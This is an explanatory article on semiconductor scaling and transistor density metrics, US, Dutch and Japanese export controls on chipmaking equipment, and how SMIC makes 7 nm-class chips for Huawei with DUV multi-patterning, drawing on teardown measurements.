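# Can sanctions keep China from making advanced chips, and can stacking circuits replace shrinking transistors?

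## What makes a chip advanced?

A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. China is trying to make its own without the machines those companies rely on. Export controls led by the United States stop it from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes the most advanced chips it can with older equipment. SMIC's best-known customer is Huawei, which designs phone processors and AI chips. In May 2026 Huawei announced another workaround, a method called LogicFolding that stacks layers of computing circuits on top of each other. The first phone chip to use it went on sale that autumn.

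To judge either approach, it helps to know what chipmakers gain by shrinking circuits and how little you can learn about those gains from the name of a manufacturing process.

### Why smaller was better

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current runs through a sliver of silicon called the channel, and the voltage on an electrode beside it, the gate, turns the current on or off. Four transistors make a NAND gate, a circuit whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and with enough NAND gates engineers can build a circuit for any calculation. A few dozen transistors make a flip-flop, which holds one bit between ticks of the chip's clock. A logic chip, which computes rather than stores data, contains billions of transistors in circuits like these, plus the wiring between them.

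For about three decades a smaller transistor was better in every respect. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out why in the 1970s. If a chipmaker shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lowers the voltage by the same factor, the transistor switches in about 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster. The energy of each switch is proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the gate holds per volt) and V is the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², about a third. Even with the faster clock, each transistor draws half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so a square millimetre holds twice as many transistors and gives off the same heat as before. Factories process silicon a whole wafer at a time, and a wafer of smaller transistors did not cost twice as much to make, so each transistor got cheaper too.

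All of this depends on the voltage falling, and around 2005 it stopped falling. A little current leaks through a transistor even when it is off. To work at a lower supply voltage, a transistor has to turn on at a lower gate voltage, and each 60 to 100 millivolt cut in that threshold increases the leakage roughly tenfold. Chips with hundreds of millions of transistors could not tolerate that much leakage. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switching falls only to 0.7 of its previous value in Dennard's calculation, so twice as many transistors in the same area give off 1.4 times the heat, even if the clock gets no faster. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown of a recent SMIC chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis, date the change to the mid-2000s and say chipmakers have had to work harder for each gain since. Shrinking still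 helps, because each transistor uses somewhat less energy than the last generation's. Stacking two layers doubles the transistors over a given area without making any of them smaller, which is a large part of why the people who try it worry about heat.

### Why "7 nm" is only a name

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. According to Intel, node names matched the length of physical features of the transistor for decades, but the industry dropped that practice many years ago. For a while afterward, each new number was still about 0.7 times the one before, as in 90 nm, 65 nm, 45 nm and 32 nm. Shrinking a transistor's length and width to 0.7 times their previous size halves its area, roughly doubling the density. Mark Bohr complained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* that some companies then kept lowering the number even when density had barely risen or had not risen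 at all. Bohr directed process architecture at Intel, so he had a stake in the matter, but the numbers support his complaint.

In March 2017 Intel said its "10 nm" process fit 100.8 million transistors into a square millimetre. It estimated that the "10 nm" processes of Samsung and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads contract chipmaking, reached about half that density, as Merritt reported in *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (2017). Intel's "10 nm" was about as dense as TSMC's "7 nm", according to IT World Canada's *Intel node rename*, and Intel later changed its names to line up with TSMC's. The newest names use angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, which is why Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16 contain an A. These names are no more literal, and Intel itself treats the angstrom figure purely as a name, according to PC Gamer's *Nanometer no more*.

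SMIC calls its process generations N+1, N+2 and N+3, names that, unlike "7 nm", don't suggest a measurement. Analysts classify all three as "7 nm-class" by comparing them with TSMC's.

### The distances that do count

The useful measure of how advanced a chip is is its transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Designers generally assemble a chip from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks such as a NAND gate or a flip-flop, instead of drawing each transistor. The cells are all the same height so that they fit together in long rows. Transistor density then depends mostly on two distances.

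Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next along the row, and it sets how wide a cell has to be. Cell height depends on the wiring. Just above the transistors lie several levels of fine copper lines, and the metal pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. A cell has to be tall enough for a certain number of lines to cross it. On N+3, Ahmad and Wagner measured a metal pitch of 40 nm on the wiring level that sets the height, with room for 5.7 lines, so the cell is 5.7 × 40 = 228 nm tall. The gate pitch is 57 nm, and all three distances are far larger than 7 nm.

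The same teardown shows how directly density depends on the pitches. The team also cut open a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process and found the same 57 nm gate pitch as in N+3, but a cell height of 240 nm instead of 228 nm. The N+3 cell is shorter by a factor of 1.053, and N+3 is denser by the same factor, at 113.4 MTr/mm² compared with 107.7 for N6.

Multiplying gate pitch by cell height still leaves something out, because cells need a gap between them. Older processes left two dummy gates there and newer ones leave one. When Intel made that change at its 10 nm node it gained about 20%, according to SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, without touching the gate pitch. Bohr's answer was to count the transistors in two real cells. One is the two-input NAND gate, small and found everywhere, and the other is the scan flip-flop, large and nearly as common. The result is the Bohr metric:

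density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in a typical design. In N+3, for example, the NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, two for the gates and one for the gap, which gives an area of 171 × 228 nm, or 0.039 square micrometres. With four transistors, its density is about 103 MTr/mm². For the weighted total to reach 113.4, the flip-flop's density must be about 130. A shortcut posted on a SemiWiki forum avoids calculating each cell's density by dividing 1.48 by the product of cell height and gate pitch, which gives 114 for N+3.

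Bohr wanted chipmakers to report the size of their on-chip memory cells separately, since chips differ so much in how much memory they carry. He also warned against dividing a finished chip's transistor count by its area, because the result depends heavily on the designer's choices. Density also doesn't determine speed, since two processes with the same Bohr figure can need quite different voltages to reach the same clock rate.

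### From a design to a working chip

Chipmaking starts with engineers writing code that describes what the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) programs, most of them from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, translate the code into standard cells, place the cells in rows and route the wires. The factory specifies how close two lines may run and how a transistor behaves next to its neighbour. The programs produce one or more patterns for each layer of the chip, and a mask maker writes each pattern onto a plate called a mask.

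Lithography copies the patterns onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A machine spreads a light-sensitive film over the wafer, and a scanner shines light through the mask and a lens that shrinks the image to a quarter of its size, exposing one patch of the wafer at a time. A developer then washes away part of the film, leaving the pattern as a stencil. Next, a plasma etches away the material that the stencil leaves bare. Deposition adds insulators, the metal of the gates and the copper of the wires, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. A polisher flattens the surface, and the cycle starts again with the next mask. The SMIC chip that Ahmad and Wagner took apart, Huawei's Kirin 9030, has fourteen levels of wiring above its transistors, with a pitch that widens from 32.5 nm at the bottom to 4,600 nm at the top.

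Testing follows while the chips, or dies, are still together on the wafer. Fine probes touch each die's contacts, and a tester runs signals through it. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Dust, a misplaced layer or a broken line can ruin a die. A large die has more area where such flaws can occur, so large chips have lower yields than small ones made with the same process.

Packaging is the last step. A saw cuts the wafer into dies, and machines mount the good ones on a base that connects them to memory and the outside world. In a phone, the memory usually sits in its own package on top of the processor. An AI chip needs data much faster than that arrangement can deliver, so its maker puts the logic die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine connections. A single logic die cannot grow beyond about 850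 mm², according to the research group Epoch AI, so designers place several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Huawei's logic stacking also belongs to this stage. It uses hybrid bonding to join two layers of circuits face to face, copper to copper.

### Why the colour of the light matters

The step that China has most trouble with is lithography, and the reason is optical. Fine lines on a mask scatter the light that passes through them, and the finer the lines, the wider the light spreads. A lens that misses too much of it forms no image. The Rayleigh formula puts this in numbers:

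smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in, and k₁ covers everything else, from the light-sensitive film to the angle of the illumination. Engineers have spent decades lowering k₁, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. The smallest possible half-pitch is then 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or just under 36 nm, which makes a pitch of about 71 nm. Factories need some margin, so they stop near 80 nm. For example, three of the middle wiring levels in the SMIC chip have pitches of 80 to 82 nm.

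Its finest level has a pitch of 32.5 nm. Printing that in one exposure would need a k₁ of 0.11, which is less than half the physical minimum, and better lens films or masks can't make up the difference. SMIC instead builds the fine pattern in several coarser steps, a technique called multi-patterning. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With an NA of 0.33, they need a k₁ of only 0.40 for the same pitch, so they can print it in one exposure.

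Fine lines alone do not make a process advanced. The 32.5 nm pitch on N+3 is tighter than the 36 nm that Ahmad and Wagner give for Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A. Yet N+3 holds 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than 18A can. Intel has moved the power lines to the back of the chip, so the wires on the front carry less and can be further apart.

### Where the leading processes stand

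Density figures for the newest processes come from analysts and the trade press more often than from the chipmakers, and they do not always agree. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) gives 236 MTr/mm² for TSMC's N2 and 184 for Intel's 18A. The analysis firm TechInsights put them at 313 and 238, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. The TechInsights figures are about 30% higher for both processes, so N2 is denser in either set, but figures from different sets are not comparable. The table uses the lower set, which fits the Bohr metric and the SMIC measurements.

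The density of A16, TSMC's process aimed at AI chips, has to be estimated. TSMC promises 1.07 to 1.10 times the density of N2P, a refined N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Applying that ratio to N2's figure gives roughly 253 to 260. Logic alone may do a little better, because the ratio covers a mix of logic, memory and analog circuits, and memory now shrinks poorly. A16's schedule has also slipped, and TSMC now expects volume production in 2027. In October 2026, 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026) still described A16 as ready for production in the second half of that year, with real volume depending on customers' product cycles.

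The date for SMIC's N+3 comes from a Kirin 9030 phone containing a memory package with a code for week 45 of 2025, which dates the phone to the very end of that year. TSMC's N6, which is slightly less dense than N+3, was in its sixth year of volume production in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report. TSMC's N5, which is clearly denser, also dates from 2020. SMIC therefore reached a density in late 2025 that TSMC had passed five years earlier.

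| Process | Density per layer (MTr/mm²) | Volume production | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | late 2025 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| Intel 18A | 184 | late 2025 | TrendForce |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | 2024 | Epoch AI; TSMC |
| TSMC N2 | 236 | fourth quarter of 2025 | TrendForce; TSMC |
| TSMC A16 | about 253–260 (estimate) | expected 2027 | Tom's Hardware |

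## What do the sanctions withhold, and what still gets through?

The sanctions meant to keep China from making advanced chips are a set of licence requirements, most of them American and some Dutch or Japanese, each covering a particular machine, component, program or customer. A company that wants to sell a listed item to China has to ask a government for permission, and governments have refused it for the most advanced items.

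The American rules reach furthest because they also cover foreign-made goods that use American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, and nobody may send American goods to a company on it without a licence. The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control a foreign-made item if American software or equipment helped to make it. The de minimis rule lets BIS control a foreign-made item if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, normally 25% for China.

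### Huawei loses its foundry

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. For a year this hardly affected the chips Huawei designed, because TSMC made them in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment, and in August it extended the rule to almost any chip bound for Huawei. Practically every advanced factory uses American equipment, so TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei that September. Until then Huawei had been the only customer on TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, one of the first on N5, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei's flagship phones switched to Qualcomm processors, which export controls limited to 4G. SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020.

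Those rules targeted named companies, but on 7 October 2022 BIS restricted a whole level of technology. It required licences for American equipment going to any factory in China that makes logic chips of the 16/14 nm class or better, and set comparable limits for memory. It also barred "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) from supporting such factories without a licence, even when the equipment is foreign. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added 140 companies to the Entity List.

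### Which lithography machines can China buy?

China has never received an EUV machine. The Dutch government blocked a sale by ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes them, at the last minute in 2019 under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Washington could not forbid the sale itself because the machine contained too little American technology to cross the de minimis threshold for US export controls, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes new controls. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, instead lobbied the Dutch prime minister, and the export licence lapsed.

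EUV machines were already on the European Union's common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but the better DUV machines were not. The Dutch government therefore wrote a national order for chipmaking equipment missing from that list, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 30 June 2023). The order took effect on 1 September 2023 and applies to exports outside the EU, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023). ASML could deliver some machines under existing licences until the end of the year. Shortly before 1 January 2024, the government partly revoked a licence for two of the newest models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

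In October 2023 the United States began to restrict two slightly older machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, because they contain some American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what that meant for the country's sovereignty. BIS had cut the de minimis threshold for American content in these machines to zero when the buyer was an advanced Chinese factory. The American rule does not apply where the exporting country has an equivalent control, and the Dutch adopted one in September 2024. Since then ASML has applied to The Hague instead of Washington for export licenses, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

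The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that officials decide on licences case by case and that the measure is "not an export ban". For the newest DUV machines, however, it works like one, since ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect any from 2024 onward.

| ASML machine | Licence for China | What happens in practice |
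|---|---|---|
| EUV, all models | required | no machine has ever shipped |
| DUV immersion, NXT:2000i and newer | Dutch, since September 2023 | Chinese customers told not to expect delivery from 2024 |
| DUV immersion, NXT:1970i and 1980i | US from late 2023, Dutch since September 2024 | case by case |
| Older and simpler DUV | no Dutch licence for the model itself | on sale, but US limits still apply at blacklisted and advanced factories |

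Overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another, separates the second row from the third. It matters a great deal in multi-patterning. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives an overlay of 1.6 nm for a DUV machine approved for China and below 1 nm for ASML's latest, the NXT:2150i.

Japan matters because Nikon is the only other established maker of immersion machines and Tokyo Electron is a leading supplier of etching and deposition equipment. Since July 2023 Japanese companies have needed a licence to send 23 types of chipmaking equipment to China.

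### Memory and design software

On 2 December 2024, BIS imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule covers any stack with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that every generation then in production exceeded. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Only Micron is American, so BIS again used the foreign direct product rule to cover the other two. The control applies only to HBM sold separately. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the processor rules, and someone soon exploited this gap.

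The rules on design software have been the least stable. Since August 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell China software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used in TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A. Chinese companies not on the blacklist could still buy other American design software until late May 2025, when BIS sent letters to the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring a licence for sales to China. These "is-informed" letters let BIS impose a requirement on individual companies without publishing a rule. BIS withdrew the requirement about six weeks later, at the start of July, as part of a trade deal with Beijing, and the suppliers restored access.

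### Can ASML still service the machines?

Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment for as long as they run, so cutting off service would threaten the machines China already has. ASML is currently allowed to service most of them. One clear limit, described in ASML's annual report for 2025, is the American restriction on US persons who support advanced factories in China. The restriction doesn't cover ASML's other engineers, though some parts need their own licence. The Dutch also gave themselves more room to act in January 2025 with an amendment, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). It based the 2023 order partly on the Strategic Services Act, which covers transfers of software and technology, among other things.

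In April 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill that would change this, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Under the version that went to the House committee, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), officials would first have 90 days to list the factories that make advanced chips and the "chokepoint" equipment, roughly the kinds that no Chinese company makes in volume at a comparable standard. The United States would then try to persuade allied governments to bar that equipment from all of China and to refuse almost everything to the listed factories.

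After 240 days, or 300 with a waiver, the Commerce Department has to impose the controls itself on any country that has not agreed to them. For the listed factories, it would claim authority over any foreign item with "more than zero percent" controlled American content. It used this method on the 1970i and 1980i, and would now apply it to nearly everything. If an ally later adopts equivalent rules, the American ones can lapse for that country. The Senate's version for the defence bill gives allies 150 days and covers every DUV immersion machine, according to Amuse on X.

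By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. She also reported that negotiators had softened the clause on servicing, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than being banned outright. How much softer this is depends on the wording. The House text from April also required only a licence, but under it officials would judge servicing requests by the same standard as equipment sales, which is a presumption of denial.

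The Dutch government wants the bill dropped. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions go "much, much too far" and that the government was trying to separate the bill from the defence budget. A vote was likely in mid-December, and a 240-day deadline would then give allies until about August 2027 to comply. ASML could also face conflicting laws, since IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

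### How restricted goods still reach China

The largest flow of equipment has been legal. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's equipment sales at about 15% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. ASML's own figures, which include servicing, put the share at 36.1% in 2024 and 29.1% in 2025. The Hindustan Times also cites an estimate that the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. That estimate probably counts only immersion machines, because ASML sold 653 DUV machines of all kinds worldwide in 2024 and 2025 and China was its biggest market. Whichever machines it counts, more than half arrived after the first Dutch limits took effect.

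Buyers had time to stockpile because governments discussed each rule long before it took effect. Under the MATCH Act, officials could extend the deadline only if they certified that doing so serves national security despite the risk that China would use the extra time to stockpile again.

A second weakness is that many controls depend on who is buying. ASML said in 2024 that the American limits on its mid-range immersion machines applied to a small number of advanced factories. The same machine could go to a factory that makes older chips, and once it is in China it is hard to be sure that it stays at that factory. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that a bridge for carrying wafers connects two SMIC buildings in Shanghai, only one of which was under American restrictions. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts's office promises that the bill would close such "entity-specific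 loopholes". The bill would also cover parts, such as the light sources and optics that Chinese toolmakers could build into their own machines.

Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung during 2024, before the December rule. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei bought 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C AI chips at eight stacks each. According to SemiAnalysis, after the rule took effect, intermediaries had Samsung's HBM packaged with a cheap logic chip so that it could leave Taiwan as an ordinary processor, using solder weak enough for someone in China to remove the memory.

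The phone memory that Ahmad and Wagner found in Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro is ordinary Samsung memory, of a generation that has shipped in volume only since 2022. Huawei cannot have bought it before the 2020 cut-off, so either somebody had a licence to supply it or the chips reached Huawei through intermediaries.

The most damaging documented leak involved TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a logic die made by TSMC, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC traced the design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time, and stopped shipping to it. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies, which gave it a large supply of AI chips without needing Chinese factories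 to make them.

BIS closed that route in January 2025 by requiring foundries to assume that any chip of the 16/14 nm class or better is a restricted AI processor unless shown otherwise. The usual proof is confirmation from an approved packaging company that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule still leaves room for phone and car chips from Chinese companies that are not blacklisted. In May 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi launched a processor with 19 billion transistors, made on a 3 nm-class TSMC process that packs them roughly twice as densely as the best process SMIC offers Huawei. A September 2025 rule would have extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, but President Trump agreed that autumn to suspend it for a year.

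### Finished AI chips

Separate rules govern the AI chips that foreign companies make and sell to China, and these have loosened and tightened with American politics. The first limits came with the October 2022 package. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a processor one generation behind its Blackwell chips, case by case, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Sjoerdsma has complained that this is inconsistent with American demands on the Dutch. Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling the H200 to China, Eastland reports, though less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October 2026. In November the Commerce Department took a first step towards stopping Chinese companies from renting large clusters of advanced chips remotely. Two more bills are attached to the defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales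 of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.

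## How does China make 7 nm-class chips without EUV machines?

SMIC uses multi-patterning, an existing technique that lets it make lines 32.5 nm apart with machines that print them no closer than about 80 nm. Intel relied on it for its 10 nm chips, and TSMC's first 7 nm process had no EUV layers either. Those companies could switch to EUV once multi-patterning's extra steps became too much trouble, but SMIC has to keep adding steps without EUV machines.

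### How one line becomes four

The simplest form of multi-patterning prints and etches every other line, then prints and etches the lines in between, so two sets of lines spaced 80 nm apart become one set spaced 40 nm apart. The two sets must be aligned precisely. If the scanner places the second set 3 nm too far to the right, the spacing alternates between 43 and 37 nm. Finer spacing takes a third and a fourth exposure, each with its own error. SemiWiki describes Chinese researchers in 2023 considering six masks for a single layer.

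Spacers avoid most of this, because the scanner prints the lines only once and thin films multiply them. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC makes N+3's fins this way. A fin is an upright sliver of silicon that carries a transistor's current. On N+3, the scanner prints lines 128 nm apart and the fins end up 32 nm apart. The other widths below are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic work.

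1. The scanner prints lines 40 nm wide and 128 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. An etch copies them into a sacrificial layer, leaving strips called mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats everything, mandrels and floor alike, with an even film 24 nm thick.
3. A plasma that etches straight down clears the film from the tops of the mandrels and from the floor. On the sides the film is as tall as the mandrel, so it survives as a 24 nm wall, or spacer, on each side.
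4. Another etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing. The two spacers from one mandrel are 40 + 24 = 64 nm apart. The distance to the next mandrel's spacers is 128 − 64 = 64 nm, so the lines now stand evenly at half the printed pitch.
5. An etch copies the spacers into a second sacrificial layer, where they become the new mandrels, and the factory repeats steps 2 to 4 with a film 8 nm thick. The new spacers are 24 + 8 = 32 nm apart, and 64 − 32 = 32 nm separates them from their neighbours.
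6. A last etch cuts the pattern into the silicon.

Each printed line has become four fins, so the spacing has shrunk from 128 nm to 32 nm. The full sequence is self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). The version that stops after step 4 is self-aligned double patterning (SADP).

The sacrificial layers are removed during manufacturing, so Ahmad and Wagner inferred the 128 nm spacing from the fins. Mandrels at alternating spacings of 110 and 120 nm could also have produced the fins in the processor cores, though that would be odd. A single 128 nm grid accounts for both those fins and the more complicated fin pattern in the on-chip memory.

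SMIC also appears to use SAQP for M0, its lowest and finest wiring level. The line widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, and lines formed in different spacer steps tend to differ in this way. The next two levels, M1 and M2, have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can just achieve.

### What each added step costs

With spacers, much of the precision comes from the films, which machines can grow one layer of atoms at a time, instead of from the scanner. But errors in the printed lines still carry through to the fins. If the lines in step 1 come out 42 nm wide instead of 40, the fins stand 34, 32, 30 and 32 nm apart, in a repeating pattern. Engineers call this pitch walk, and it leads to uneven line widths and uneven etching later on, according to Semiconductor Digest.

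Pitch walk can be controlled, at least in a laboratory. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a process at Demokritos, a Greek research centre, that started from lines 90 nm apart and ended with an average pitch walk of 0.5 nm. Rough edges were a bigger problem, as the finished lines were wavy, with an edge roughness of about 2.2 nm on fins only 7 nm wide at the top.

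The harder problem is that spacers can only make long parallel lines. The film also wraps around the ends of each mandrel, so the lines form closed loops, but a chip needs separate segments. The factory therefore has to print more masks to cut the lines, and the scanner's alignment matters again. On N+3's M0 level, about 10 nm of insulator separates one line from the next. The edge of a cut has to fall within those 10 nm, which allows an error of about 5 nm either way. An overlay error of 1.6 nm, typical of a DUV machine that China may still buy, uses up about a third of that, and pitch walk and roughness add further error.

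Cuts close together also need separate masks, because each cutting mask has the same 80 nm limit as any other mask. This is why SAQP has not made EUV unnecessary, even though it can reach pitches of 19 or 20 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that a 20 nm pitch is fine enough for any 3 nm process, but that reaching it with DUV would take many cut masks.

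All of this takes machine time. An EUV scanner can print a 32.5 nm pitch in one exposure. One streamlined version of SAQP in Semiconductor Digest needs one exposure, two film depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches, before any cuts. Before EUV arrived, Kelvin Low of Samsung told Semiconductor Engineering that he expected a 7 nm chip made without it to need 80 to 85 mask layers, up from about 60 at 14 and 10 nm. SEMI, the industry's trade association, notes that more masks mean fewer finished wafers per scanner and a longer wait for each one. This is a bigger problem for SMIC than for a company that can order more of the newest scanners.

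Each extra step is also another chance to ruin a chip. If twenty extra masks each spoiled 1% of the chips, about 82% (0.99²⁰) would survive. Misalignment can do more damage than this estimate suggests, because it can affect a whole wafer at once. According to Bits&Chips, Intel struggled when it took SAQP into volume production for its 10 nm chips, even though it had access to every machine on the market.

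### Three generations, found by taking products apart

SMIC has said little about its most advanced processes. Most of what outsiders know comes from firms that buy a product, open it and measure the chip.

In early 2020, SMIC's best process in production was 14 nm. SMIC compared its next process, N+1, so favourably with its rivals' 7 nm that some reports announced a Chinese 7 nm process. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called those reports wrong.

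In 2022 TechInsights opened a MinerVa Bitcoin-mining machine and found an SMIC chip that it classed as 7 nm. The chip had been shipping since July 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*. Each chip measured only 19.3 mm², and a machine held 360 of them. A mining chip is an easier first product for a new process because it is small and repeats one simple calculation.

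Whether N+1 deserved the 7 nm label was disputed. Jones found that its gate and metal pitches matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process and that its fins were spaced even further apart. But its cells were the same height in wiring tracks as those in TSMC's 7 nm process, and it needed only one dummy gate between cells. The resulting density was 89 million transistors per mm², close to that of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7 nm processes, so the label is fair by that measure.

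TechInsights' first images suggested that SMIC had closely copied TSMC's process, a serious charge because TSMC had already sued SMIC twice over TSMC's technology. Jones thought SMIC might have adopted elements of the process, but he saw too many differences for it to be a copy. He saw that SMIC's pitches were looser and some of its space-saving techniques were more advanced.

N+2 appeared in September 2023 in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Its processor, the Kirin 9000S, measured 107 mm², according to TechInsights, 2% more than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process. N+2 was hardly denser than N+1. Ahmad and Wagner's comparisons with N+3 imply a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm, which give about 93 MTr/mm². But SMIC could now make a complete phone processor, with large memories and many kinds of circuit, in quantities that suited a flagship phone. Huawei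 also used N+2 for two later processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. Wccftech reported that TechInsights found the same feature dimensions in the 9020 as in the 9000S, so Huawei had to make the 9020 15% larger than the 9010 to fit more into it.

N+3 arrived with the Mate 80 phones, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in their Kirin 9030 processor that December. N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2. In 2022, Jones thought SMIC could reach a second-generation 7 nm or even a 6 nm process by 2023. SMIC reached the first by then and the second two years later.

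### What the microscope found

The most detailed public measurements of N+3 come from Ahmad and Wagner (June 2026). Their team cut slices of the Kirin 9030 Pro thin enough for electrons to pass through and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. They cut some slices across the fins and others across the gates, because each direction shows a different set of wires. For comparison, they did the same with MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone chip made on N6.

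Slices through a chip can be misread. In one slice through the graphics processor, the team found rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked like an unusual logic cell. X-ray measurements of the materials showed that the cut had gone through the memory next to the logic. The smallest dimensions also come from only a few cuts, so a difference of a nanometre means little by itself.

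| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch (finest wiring) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M2 pitch (wiring between cells) | 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Density (Bohr metric, MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The N+2 column follows from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give.

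SMIC gets its density from layout as well as fine lines. Each transistor has two fins instead of the three or four in the first processes with fins, so it takes up less room but carries less current. SMIC also places each gate's contact directly above the transistor instead of beside it, which TSMC does not do on N6. Like TSMC, SMIC leaves only one dummy gate between cells.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* is one of several headlines based on the 32.5 nm pitch. The measurement is correct, but it is a misleading way to compare the two processes, as the article explains. Intel's 18A can also go down to 32 nm, but Panther Lake did not need such tight spacing because its power lines are on the back of the chip. M0 also runs only inside the cells, so tightening its pitch does not shrink a chip by much unless everything else shrinks too. SMIC's M0 lines are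 19% closer together than those on N6, but its cells are only 5% shorter. N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A, which fits about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area.

TechInsights instead compared N+3 with TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes and judged it significantly less scaled. The two teardowns agree, as Ahmad and Wagner treat a density of about 138 MTr/mm² as equal to TSMC's N5, which puts N+3 about 18% below it. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, a later reconstruction of the manufacturing steps and masks, does not change that judgment.

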